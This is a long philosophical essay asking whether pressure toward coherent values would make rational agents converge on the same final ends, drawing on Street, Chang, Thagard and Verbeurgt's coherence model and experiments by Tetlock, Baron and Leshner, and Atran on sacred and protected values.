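Sharon Street calls characters like this "ideally coherent eccentrics" in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Her view, a form of constructivism, holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. An ideally coherent Caligula would then have reason to torture people, and critics treat this as a serious objection. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her answer is to set aside intuitions about strictly moral reasons, because such reasons may differ from the reasons a person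 has overall. She could then call Caligula immoral without accusing him of a mistake in reasoning. Many people will find that hard to accept. But the objection works only if Caligula really is coherent, so Street and these critics agree on that point.

### Hortense and her Tuesdays

Street's title refers to Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, and no false belief explains his choice. Yet when Tuesday arrives, he cares about pain as much as anyone.

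That last detail makes it hard for the agent to carry out her plans. Street, whose discussion Petersen retells, calls the agent Hortense. Hortense books surgery for a Tuesday without anesthetic to save a little money, but she knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel unless she prevents it beforehand. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan. She could also give up and pay for the anesthetic. Street describes her as "at war with herself". Parfit stipulated that his man believes it will be just as much him who suffers on Tuesday, but Street doubts that Hortense, who plots so mercilessly against Tuesday's patient, thinks of that patient as herself in the ordinary way.

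Petersen takes this as evidence that Hortense is incoherent, and perhaps not even a single agent. She seems to change her final goals twice a week. Since Bostrom accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, Petersen thinks Bostrom cannot describe Parfit's man as having strange ends and excellent judgment about means.

The criticism seems too strong. Hortense's preferences on Monday are consistent with one another, but they conflict with her preferences on Tuesday. If she cannot prevent the change, she may be planning as well as anyone could who expects an enemy to arrive at midnight. But suppose Petersen is right that she should remove the conflict. She can either start caring about Tuesday's pain on the other six days or stop caring about it on Tuesdays. Most people would recommend the first, but either change would make her plans consistent.

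Street takes the second way out by altering the case. She imagines someone, perhaps not human, whose peculiar evolutionary history causes a psychological change every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is completely indifferent to it. He doesn't need to outwit his Tuesday self, because on Tuesday he doesn't mind the operation either. Petersen agrees that this person could be coherent, but says that he no longer has the strange preference. In Petersen's view, he always tries to avoid the distress that pain normally causes, and on Tuesdays pain doesn't cause him any.

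Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, makes the same complaint in more detail. If someone locked the character, whom he calls Indy, in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy might notice one day that he had stopped minding his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So the date isn't what he cares about. Chappell says that to test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need someone whose pain feels the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday by name.

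Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine that can produce any experience will give him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he picks Tuesday, someone will first brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that his usual calm does not protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is as irrational as Parfit thought, and seemed reasonable only because his calm had kept him from suffering on Tuesdays.

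This works well against Street's attempt to make the preference look sensible, but it does not show that the preference is incoherent. Someone who chooses the machine on Tuesday will be in agony, yet the choice may fit with everything else he wants. Chappell says that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference still seems intuitively irrational, and he is probably right that most readers will feel this, but they may be noticing a bad end rather than a conflict between ends.

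### Arbitrary ends without conflict

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives a cleaner case that separates having a strange preference from being in conflict with oneself over time. Garfield would rather have pain on any other day than an equal amount on a Monday, although pain on Mondays feels no different to him. He would choose an operation without anesthetic next Tuesday over one with anesthetic next Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a painful childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. Parfit's man is indifferent to pain on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday lies in the future, but Garfield has the same attitude to Mondays before, during and after them, so he never has to stop his later self from undoing his plans.

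The obvious objection to Garfield's preference is that it is arbitrary. In Podgorski's version of the argument, a rational agent's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, which are differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. The day of the week is an arbitrary difference between two pains, and Garfield's preferences depend on it, so he is irrational. The objection doesn't apply to a fondness for chocolate ice cream, because someone who likes the taste has a reason to choose it.

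A follower of Hume will reject the first premise, since on that view nobody needs reasons for basic preferences. Others think a preference can be permissible even if no reason supports it. Someone who thinks satisfying a person's desires is good for that person can reject the second premise. Garfield wants his pains to fall on other days, so it is better for him, at least in one way, if they do. Podgorski admits there is something odd about a desire that supplies its own justification, but the idea follows from fairly common views about well-being.

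A defender of convergence could avoid all this if arbitrariness were a kind of incoherence. Podgorski reports that the philosopher Meghan Sullivan calls the ban on arbitrary preferences an "elementary requirement of consistency and coherence", and argues that she is mistaken. If someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples, her preferences conflict. There is no such conflict if she just prefers apples to oranges for no reason. She may still be open to criticism, but only by a standard of substantive rationality.

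Podgorski leaves readers to choose between two conclusions. Garfield may be less irrational than he looks, because the best argument against him relies on disputed claims about reasons. Or he may be so plainly irrational that any theory implying otherwise must be wrong, as Parfit thought. Neither conclusion supports the argument that coherence leads agents to the same ends, because Garfield can keep his ends under the first and must give them up under the second for a reason unrelated to conflict.

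Smith's 1994 theory offers a better reply, because it required desires to be unified as well as consistent. An exception for Mondays makes Garfield's desires less unified, much as an unexplained difference between friends and strangers would. If unity is part of coherence, then coherence does count against him. But he could also unify his desires by ceasing to mind pain on any day. And Caligula's end, as much suffering as possible, has no exceptions and is about as unified as an end can be, so a demand for unity might rule out desires like Garfield's without ruling out Caligula's.

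### Scoring coherence

Philosophers often argue about coherence without saying exactly what it is. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) proposed a definition precise enough to use in a computer program. It applies to a set of elements, such as beliefs, goals or actions. A positive link joins two elements that fit together, such as an action and a goal it helps to achieve. A negative link joins two elements that resist fitting together, such as being in Paris and being in London at the same time. Each link has a weight that represents its strength.

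The reasoner then divides the elements into those she accepts and those she rejects. A division satisfies a positive link if she accepts both linked elements or rejects both, and a negative link if she accepts one and rejects the other. The division's score is the total weight of the links it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest score. Even the best division may leave some links unsatisfied.

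Under these rules, the reasoner's score stays the same if she accepts everything she used to reject and rejects everything she used to accept. If we write +1 for each accepted element and −1 for each rejected one, a division satisfies a positive link when the product of the link's two numbers is +1, and a negative link when the product is −1. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets changes the sign of both numbers in every link, so every product, and therefore the score, stays the same. The links can therefore determine which elements belong together, but not which group to accept.

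Robert's problem is an example, with invented weights. Let L be the rule "no life for money", S "save the child", E "run the hospital well" and H "fund the hospital". L supports S with a weight of 3, and E supports H with a weight of 2. S and H compete for the same million dollars, so a negative link with a weight of 4 joins them. A weaker negative link, with a weight of 1, joins L and E.

Suppose Robert accepts L and S and rejects E and H. L and S have the same status, as do E and H, so he satisfies both positive links. S and H differ in status, as do L and E, so he also satisfies both negative links and scores 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 10. If he accepts E and H and rejects L and S, he satisfies the same four links and again scores 10. He could therefore be perfectly coherent whether he saves Johnny or buys the equipment.

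If Robert gets a bonus of 1 for accepting L, perhaps because he feels surer of that rule than of anything else, saving Johnny now wins by 11 to 10. A colleague then points out that the money would save other children, which Robert had not considered. This claim, F, has a bonus of 3 because the evidence for it is good, and a positive link of 2 to H.

| Accepted elements | Links | Bonuses | Score |
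|---|---|---|---|
| L, S (no bonuses) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| E, H (no bonuses) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| L, S (bonus for L) | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| E, H (bonus for L) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| L, S, F (after adding F) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| E, H, F (after adding F) | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The hospital now wins by 15 to 14. Robert could still save Johnny while admitting that the money would save other children, but he would then accept F and reject H, losing the 2 points for the link between them. He would lose more this way than by giving up the bonus for his rule.

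In this version Robert rejects "no life for money", but he can get a better score by redescribing the choice. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest comparing problems of different sizes by dividing the score by the total weight available. Counting the bonuses, Robert has 15 points out of 16. But suppose he decides that the rule does not apply when the money saves lives, and so removes both links to L. He can then accept L, E, H and F, reject only S, and score 12 out of 12. He lets Johnny die, but he keeps his rule and has no conflict left. He could instead remove the two positive links to H, perhaps by deciding that this equipment is a poor way to help anyone. Accepting L, S and F would then give 12 out of 12 for the transplant. The score does not determine which links he was entitled to remove.

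*The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* argues that this definition of coherence raises at least three difficult problems as an explanation of how people draw reasonable conclusions, though the arithmetic above does not depend on how people think. The definition also covers only conflicts between pairs, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, whereas Robert's original three opinions conflicted only when he held all of them together. A ban on accepting all three is not symmetrical, because rejecting all three satisfies it, so a definition that also covered such bans might break some of the ties that this one leaves. It would be less likely to help with Caligula, because his ranking mirrors the reformer's independently of this definition.

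### Finding the most coherent set

Even a superintelligent agent may have to settle for an approximation of the highest-scoring division once it has many ends and beliefs. Robert can check every division because five elements allow only 32, but 100 elements allow more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

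Some methods of approximating maximum coherence give results that depend on where the reasoner begins. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe one that considers elements one at a time and never revises an earlier decision. They warn that it can accept the weaker of two competing hypotheses if that one comes first, and they thought that people with limited attention and memory might reason a little like this. Another method starts from a random division of the elements into accepted and rejected, then repeatedly moves whichever element would raise coherence most, until no single move would help.

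Robert could easily get stuck if he used the second method. Suppose he has already decided to save Johnny and accepts L, S and F, which gives him 14 points. Giving up the rule about money would reduce his score to 9, and accepting H would reduce it to 10. Every other single change would lower it too. To reach 15, he would have to change his mind about L, S, E and H together. A director who started with E, H and F would already have 15 points and no reason to move. The two have identical links and bonuses, so they differ only because of where they started.

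This dependence on the starting point is a failure of search, and a more skilled reasoner would often avoid it. But a reasoner who checked every division would still find the original tie at 10. An intermediate case arises when an agent searches well but not exhaustively. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted a method that guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible score, and Robert's 14 points are more than 93 percent of 15. An agent could therefore meet the guarantee and still choose either the child or the hospital.

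### Whether agents could share the favored inputs

A defender of convergence can appeal to the bonuses. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish a "pure" coherence problem, which favors no elements, from a "discriminating" one, which favors some but may still reject them if they fit badly with the rest. (In a third kind, the "foundational", the favored elements need no support from the others.) Science is discriminating because it gives priority to observation and experiment. Thagard and Verbeurgt use this priority to answer the old complaint that a coherent system of beliefs might be a consistent fairy tale. Scientists with very different theories can come to agree because the world gives them the same observations.

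Perhaps ends work similarly. If every rational agent gave priority to the same inputs, different starting points might matter little. In the illustration, the bonus for L can vary between directors. As long as it is below 2, every director who finds the most coherent set will fund the hospital, even though some began more attached to the rule than others. So coherence can produce agreement among people who start with somewhat different ends.

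But a director who accepts the same fact about the other children and gives L a bonus of 3 would still save Johnny, by 16 to 15. The fact also matters only through its link to H, and the weight of that link depends on what the director cares about. Someone who cared nothing for children would give it a weight of zero. Caligula would give it a negative weight, since for him saving children counts against spending the money. Sharing the facts is therefore not enough, because the agents must also share, at least roughly, a view of what the facts count in favor of.

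A defender could say that some evaluative inputs are as available to everyone as observations are. The badness of pain is the natural candidate, since anyone who has been in pain seems to know about it without argument. This is a serious suggestion, but it means that coherence alone does not produce the agreement. If agents should favor the input because it is correct, substantive rationality produces the agreement and coherence only spreads it through their other ends. If they merely happen to favor it, perhaps because of shared biology, the agreement is the kind of accident Smith was trying to rule out.

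Thagard and Verbeurgt wrote that the problem is even more serious for ethics than for science, because it is not obvious what could make a judgment such as "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people" legitimate. They hoped that the relative objectivity of factual reasoning would sometimes carry over to ethics, and it might where a moral judgment rests on a factual mistake. Joe Carlsmith has a related worry about philosophers who define the normative truth as whatever their inquiry would end in. Their inquiry could end in "maximize bricks!", and that would then be the right answer because nothing outside the inquiry could correct it.

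### Parity and commitment

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) suggests that an agent that could reasonably have reached other ends need not have picked its ends by luck. She considers choices in which one option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall, such as the choice between careers in law and philosophy. She argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good.

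In Chang's example, you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But you may reasonably find that it isn't. So the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument and thinks it applies to larger choices as well. A slightly higher salary in law need not make law the better choice for someone torn between law and philosophy.

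The scores in Robert's example cannot represent parity. Two sets with 10 points each are equal, so a bonus of 1 point makes either one better. If Robert's options are on a par, a donor could offer another $5,000 for equipment and he would still be just as torn. He also doesn't need to put a price on Johnny's life to compare the options. Chang notes that people often call values incommensurable because some goods, such as human life, seem "sacred" and share no common unit with ordinary ones. She replies that we can rank things without a unit, as when we judge a lifetime's achievement better than a slice of pie. Someone who holds a value sacred in Tetlock's sense would object to the ranking itself, and would probably deny that Robert's choice was hard in Chang's sense.

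A defender of convergence will suspect that apparent parity is just ignorance, and that more information would show one option to be better. Chang answers that you have authority over which dessert tastes better to you, so ignorance cannot explain every case. For other choices she asks only for practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. You might need little confidence to act as if you turned off the kitchen lights, but a great deal to act as if you did not leave a baby in the car. This standard makes parity plausible in many choices between careers, but hardest to establish where a child will die, since Robert would need to be very sure that he had not overlooked a reason.

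When options are on a par, Chang says, a person can commit to one of them. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts outside the person's will, from "will-based" reasons, which a person creates by committing to some feature of an option. Two people with the same given reasons may therefore have most reason to choose different careers, without either making a mistake. One may have most reason to become a philosopher because she has committed to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and the other to become a lawyer because she has committed to the financial security of law.

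If this extends to final ends, convergence fails even among people who reason carefully from good information. It plausibly does, because people who commit to a spouse or a cause often come to want the good of that person or cause for its own sake. Smith could say, as he did about beer and wine, that both people agree on what anyone with a given commitment has reason to do, but they would still want different things.

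In *Selected Publications*, an annotated list of her work, Chang contrasts her view of hard choices with that of Sergio Tenenbaum, who thinks they need no special explanation. He thinks they are difficult because people must specify their alternatives and ends within certain rational constraints, as they must in easy choices too. His view resembles the specificationism on which Petersen relies. On such a view, Robert's task would be to work out what running a hospital well means, and two careful directors could still work it out differently.

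Chang's view would not justify Caligula's ends, because commitment can settle a matter only after the given reasons have left the options on a par. She objects that Kantians who trace every reason to the will leave people free to will themselves reasons to maim and murder. In a later paper, Chang (2022) describes her topic as substantive rationality. So she allows several permissible ends within limits that reasons set, and a merely coherent agent could be well outside those limits.

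Chang says people facing a hard choice may drift instead of committing, which means choosing an option without putting themselves behind any feature of it. If Robert buys the equipment because it will please the board, he has drifted. He acts against none of his given reasons, provided the options were on a par, but we learn little from his choice about what he wants for its own sake.

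## How people resolve conflicts between sacred and secular values

Participants in the hospital experiment judged Robert rather than deciding for themselves whether to save Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues told the 228 participants what Robert had decided and how long he had taken, and then asked what they thought of him. Some read the taboo version, with the million dollars, and others read the tragic version, with the second boy. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much thought. He then either saved Johnny or did not.

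Participants rated the decision on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers combined several of the ratings, such as how bad, foolish, immoral and disgusting the decision was, into one measure of outrage.

| Choice and outcome | Slow, difficult decision | Quick, easy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: the hospital keeps the money | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Money or Johnny: Robert saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
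| Two boys: Robert saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Two boys: Robert saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People were angrier with Robert when he deliberated for a long time between saving Johnny and money than when he decided quickly (4.48 on average, against 3.23). If the choice was between Johnny and another boy's life, long deliberation made them less angry (3.18, against 4.37 for a quick decision). Even when Robert saved Johnny, people judged him more harshly if he had deliberated for a long time over the money first.

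Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the harm that comparison does to a sacred value: "to compare is to destroy". The longer Robert spends weighing a child's life against money, the more damage he does, and he cannot undo it by saving Johnny afterwards. When he instead weighs one boy's life against another's, he treats both as precious, so taking longer to decide shows respect.

The results could also arise because people judge what Robert cares about by how much he hesitates. A director who agonizes over whether a boy matters more than salaries probably cares less about the boy than one who decides at once. If he chooses easily between two dying boys, he may not care much about either. Observers could infer this without thinking that comparison is harmful in itself. Robert's decision also affected their outrage more than the time he took. When money was at stake, outrage averaged 5.41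 if the hospital kept it and 2.45 if Johnny got his liver.

### Outrage and cleansing

Which trades people find outrageous depends on their politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students, recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, about things Americans could legally buy and things they could not. The five routine purchases included food, a house and a lawyer's services. The nine taboo ones included organs, votes, the right to adopt an orphan, and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. The researchers defined moral outrage as a mixture of anger, harsh judgments of character and a wish to punish, which could extend to people who failed to punish others. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

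Unlike the other groups, the libertarians were hardly bothered by the taboo trades. They were angriest at "moral busy bodies" who want to stop other people from making deals. The socialists disliked even some of the routine purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying for doctors and lawyers. Only 12 of the students counted as libertarians and 14 as socialists, so the exact differences may not mean much. But the pattern suggests that the same trade can create a conflict for one person and none for another, depending on their values.

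People also responded with what Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing, or reaffirming a value after something has threatened it. The researchers asked the students whether they would help to defeat a fictitious ballot proposition to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Both liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had just read about the taboo trades than if they had not yet read about them (5.68 against 4.35 for liberals, 5.46 against 4.48 for conservatives). In the hospital experiment, people were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after reading about the money than after reading about the two boys (4.88 against 4.06). They were especially willing if Robert had thought about the money for a long time, whichever way he decided.

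None of these people had sold a baby or priced a child, but Tetlock and colleagues think that merely considering the trade made them feel tainted. They admit that the questions may instead have made baby auctions seem more likely and organs seem scarcer, in which case volunteering was a sensible response. The effect was also modest, accounting for about 7 or 8 percent of the variation in people's answers, and people were only saying what they intended to do.

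Outrage and cleansing don't settle a conflict between two values. Someone who condemns a trade and then volunteers to prevent such trades keeps the same ends, and perhaps holds them more firmly. She may not have felt much conflict to begin with. According to Tetlock and colleagues, many participants seemed to reject the offensive idea quickly and consider the matter closed. Hanselmann and Tanner argued that a sacred value can make a decision easier because the person refuses to trade it at all. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns, as they had predicted. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, in *What's bad is easy*, likewise try to distinguish truly taboo choices from merely difficult or confusing ones.

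This is a problem for premise 1, which holds that coherence pressure acts on people's ends when they resolve conflicts between values. A director who is disgusted by the million-dollar question and answers it in a second has no conflict to resolve. The premise can apply only to people who feel drawn to both values, or who have to keep thinking after their first refusal.

### Making a forbidden trade acceptable

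Tetlock's claim that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine or tragic suggests that such people exist. *Coping With Trade-Offs* (Tetlock, 2000) reviews the research behind the claim, and *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post about that review on the blog Bet On It, gives figures from one of the experiments. About 90 percent of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperation would drive poor people to sell, and that there might be other ways to solve the shortage.

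Tetlock then changed the proposal to meet these complaints. The poor would get vouchers for organs or babies, everyone would have a generous guaranteed income, and all non-market methods would already have failed. Even so, 60 percent remained opposed. If nobody changed from support to opposition, a third of the opponents gave way. That is a substantial change, but "often" somewhat overstates it.

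These people also probably responded to a changed proposal rather than a new description of the same one. Someone who opposes organ sales because the poor will sell their kidneys in desperation has a good reason to reconsider if nobody will be desperate. In the original argument, by contrast, Robert had two descriptions of the same million dollars. The hospital experiment doesn't supply such a case either, because choosing between a boy and a million dollars is a different choice from choosing between two boys. Both experiments show that people treat taboo and tragic trades differently, but neither shows them resolving the same choice in two ways, as frame dependence requires.

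Most of the objectors still refused after Tetlock had dealt with the most common objections, and these people may tell us more about coherence. They may have had other reasons, such as a belief that nobody should sell a human body on any terms. Or their complaints about poverty may have been rationalizations for a refusal that never depended on them. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

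Two other experiments by Tetlock and colleagues bear on how freely people invent such reasons. In one, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to cover towns with a high risk of fire and burglary. Some learned that the population of the risky towns was 85 percent Black. Liberals who learned this were especially likely to say that everyone should pay the same price. They could have removed the conflict between fairness and profit by doubting the risk figures or deciding that equal prices would earn more in the long run, but they were no more inclined than other students to say either. They said the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and should not charge different prices even if doing so earned more.

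Christian fundamentalists in the second experiment did reject factual claims. The researchers asked 225 students about claims including one that Jesus would not have died on the cross if Pilate had trusted his first judgment and refused to order the crucifixion. The more fundamentalist students resisted such claims, averaging 7.4 on a 9-point scale, but resisted less when the same reasoning concerned ordinary people. Someone who already believes that God planned these events has a reason to doubt that they could easily have gone differently, so this resistance is not necessarily a case of bending the facts to protect a sacred value. The students did not appear to give up an end in either experiment, although the fundamentalists' value seems to have influenced what they were willing to believe.

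### Protected values under questioning

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, challenged people's principles more directly. They define a protected value as one that a person says no benefit could justify violating. They suspected that some people endorse "no benefit is worth the sacrifice of a rainforest" without looking for possible exceptions, such as a cure for malaria, much as they might agree that all apples are red.

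In their first experiment they interviewed 50 students about 13 actions. 28 percent of the students said that eating tuna was never acceptable if the fishing boats killed many dolphins, and 90 percent said the same about a company dumping trash in a river. Across all the actions, 57 percent of the answers expressed a protected value. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable, and invited them to change their answers. The students thought of a counterexample for 53 percent of the protected values. On average, 23 percent of the counterexamples led to a change, and the students changed about 10 percent of all the protected answers.

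So in most cases a student could describe a benefit great enough to justify an action and still say that no benefit was great enough. The two statements plainly conflicted, and the interviewer had offered an easy way to reconcile them. A few students may have thought their examples were too far-fetched to count. To check for this, Baron and Leshner ran a second study, with 50 people online, that let participants say the exceptions were imaginary or too difficult to recognize in practice. Participants chose those options in only 13.5 percent of cases. In 38 percent, they still said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

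In two later experiments, people changed their protected values more. In one, people gave up the protected value 40 percent of the time when they thought of a counterexample and 5 percent of the time when they could not. In the other, with 63 participants, asking for counterexamples reduced the share of protected answers from 48 to 34 percent. But for the values that Baron and Leshner had not asked the same people to question, the share hardly changed (46 percent before and 47 percent after). Finding an exception to one absolute rule apparently did not lead people to look for exceptions to others, so the pressure to be coherent affected only the rules they were asked to examine.

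Most of the counterexamples people produced in this experiment traded like for like, such as some lives for more lives or some species for more species. In Tetlock's terms, they were willing to turn a taboo trade into a tragic one but less willing to accept money. The idea may have come from earlier questions, because Baron and Leshner had already asked them about such trades, for instance a vaccine that kills 100 children and saves 1,000. Without those questions, the counterexamples would be good evidence that people make this distinction even when nobody has suggested it.

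Baron and Leshner studied conflicts between protected values by asking 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programs, such as famine relief in Africa, life-saving surgery for the poor or the preservation of Native American languages. People chose one program over the other in 53 percent of the conflicts between protected values and 57 percent of those between ordinary values, so they were about equally willing to decide. In two thirds of the protected cases, they did not think it would be wrong to sacrifice even one of the two values. But in 23 percent of the protected cases, compared with 12 percent of the others, they said that choices like this can always be avoided. This removes the conflict by changing a belief about the world rather than either value.

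The remaining experiments used small risks. An infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so no ordinary benefit could make up for even a one-in-ten-million chance of it. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that would do some good, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but might kill a few people or drive wild species to extinction. They counted a value as protected when someone said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then.

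| Chance of harm, with the benefit certain | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People with protected values were far more cautious at every level of risk, so the label does mark a real difference. But they did not behave as if the harm were infinitely bad. This could have been because they rounded one in ten million down to zero, so Baron and Leshner ran a final experiment that also varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125. More harm made people less willing to accept an action, and the effect was about as large for protected values as for ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with what people usually say about protected values, that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

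In this last experiment, people were less willing to accept harms to their protected values if they had stated those values first (18 percent, against 36 percent when they judged the harms first). This does look like coherence pressure, since they may have been trying to be consistent with what they had just written. If so, the pressure changed their judgments of particular cases but not the principle.

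Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their studies measured opinions about what is acceptable, and they say the results do not predict behavior. These opinions also may not concern final ends. In earlier work they describe, people with a protected value for forests were less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. Someone whose final end was the survival of forests should have been more willing. These people seem to care about not destroying a forest themselves, and they could relax that rule without caring any more or less about forests.

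### Offers of money and offers of respect

The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues ran similar experiments with people who had much more at stake than American students filling in questionnaires. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes the results. The team questioned 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. The deals would have required the settlers to give up land, the refugees to give up the right to return to their former homes, and the students to give up sovereignty over Jerusalem. Some deals also included material benefits, such as large payments to families. In others, the adversary made a symbolic concession by recognizing the validity of the participants' sacred values.

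People who regarded the disputed issue as sacred took the material offers as an insult, and their opposition became more violent. Symbolic concessions, which brought no apparent material benefit, reduced their support for violence. Atran and Axelrod give the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to judge how much a symbolic concession reduced that support. But if people simply put a very high price on the land, we would expect extra money to help a little or do nothing, rather than make their opposition more violent.

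The same thing happened when the researchers asked Palestinians what their society should pay the family of a suicide bomber. Ten thousand dinars was more acceptable than a hundred thousand, and a million was much less acceptable than either. In interviews, people explained that a family might need help after losing a wage earner and a house, but that a large sum would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money. They knew which sum was larger, and they thought a larger payment would mean something different.

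In another survey, Palestinians who saw political compromise as a violation of sacred values were more willing to accept delaying a bombing to care for a sick father than to save an entire family, the father included. Atran and Axelrod explain that caring for a sick father is a duty, which people can weigh against another duty, whereas the family was at risk of retaliation, and avoiding retaliation counts as cowardice. This is closer to frame dependence than the hospital experiment, because people were more willing to delay when fewer lives were at stake, but the two situations still differ in more than their wording.

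When the researchers put similar questions to political leaders, the leaders wanted more than symbolic concessions. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas rejected a deal without the right of return, and rejected it more firmly when it included American aid. He called an apology important "but only as a beginning", because people had lost houses and land. The researchers asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would consider a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions recognized a Jewish state. He wanted the factions to show sincerity by changing their textbooks, and he wanted the border moved so that nobody could hit the airport with a shoulder-fired missile.

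Israel's history offers an example of a symbolic gesture making money acceptable. In 1951 the new state badly needed funds but would not discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. That September, Chancellor Adenauer gave a speech acknowledging the immeasurable suffering of the Jews, although he also said that most Germans had taken no part in the crimes. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted, but it was enough for the two countries to begin talks. It allowed Israelis to accept reparations without putting, or seeming to put, a price on the dead.

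Atran and Axelrod draw seven pieces of advice from cases like these. Negotiators can show respect for the other side's values, apologize for what they sincerely regret, and think carefully about whom they hold responsible for an attack. The other four suggestions concern the sacred values themselves:

- Drop outmoded claims, as Hamas could by renouncing *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the forged antisemitic tract that its covenant cites.
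- Use the vagueness of a value. The United States demanded Japan's "unconditional surrender" and then let the emperor keep his title.
- Shift the context so that another value matters more. West Point cadets must tell the truth but also feel loyal to their friends, and the army sometimes does not punish those who refuse to inform.
- Put one value first for the time being. David Ben-Gurion accepted a state without Jerusalem so that there could be a state.

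All four let people keep a value in name while changing what it requires of them now. Petersen might describe the second as specifying an end that was too vague to act on. But the result might equally be a new end under an old name, and the word "surrender" fits either reading. Ben-Gurion's case is the most interesting for premise 1, because later in life he argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza. Atran and Axelrod suggest that a provisional ranking can turn into a lasting change in what a value covers. If that happened to Ben-Gurion, a compromise over means eventually changed what he wanted, but he could have changed his view for unrelated reasons.

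### Choosing for oneself

Most of this evidence concerns how people judge someone else's conduct or a deal someone else has proposed. A person might be outraged by what Robert did and still do the same. Johar warns in *The Price of Friendship* that scenario studies have inherent limits and that people may respond differently in real dealings with one another.

Tetlock and colleagues once made participants the decision-makers by asking 330 people to set the price of fire insurance for a homeowner in a risky zone of Columbus, Ohio. The company could cover its costs and make a fair profit either by charging $1,000 in that zone and much less elsewhere, or by charging everyone $430. After naming a price, some participants learned that 70 percent of the people in the risky zone were Black. Of the 52 liberals who learned this, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of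 the 48 conservatives. The liberals cut their prices by $190 on average.

Although this was only role-play, the liberals' choice now conflicted with their values, and many of them changed the choice rather than the values. They also became more interested in attending a rally for racial equality, and a little more willing to help look for a missing student, which had nothing to do with race. Giving them a chance to correct the price first did not reduce either effect. If they had only wanted their price to agree with their principles, correcting it should have been enough, so some of them probably also wanted to feel, or to show, that they were decent people.

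People spending their own money can avoid the conflict. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People chose the better, more expensive of two items even when the cheaper one appealed to them equally. They also searched less for lower prices and were less willing to haggle. In effect, they paid extra to avoid putting a price on love. A couple who never look at cheaper rings do not have to choose between money and love, so they face no pressure to revise either value.

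When more is at stake, a taboo may restrain people less than their outrage suggests. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses the example of General George Marshall to argue that taboos on weapons can fail to restrain a decision-maker when they conflict with other norms. Marshall presumably faced something closer to the choice between two boys than to the choice between a boy and a budget.

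### Discovery, distinction or self-protection

When people change their minds about a sacred value, they may be discovering that it was never absolute. Baron and Leshner's work on small risks is the best support for this. A person who says that no benefit could justify harming a species, and then accepts a tiny chance of harming one in order to feed children, seems to have had a strong but limited preference all along. She corrects her opinion of her own values, and her final ends need not have changed. Such discoveries might encourage a defender of convergence, because they suggest that people's values are closer together than their absolute statements imply, but two people who both learn that they would trade forests for food may still disagree about how much forest to give up.

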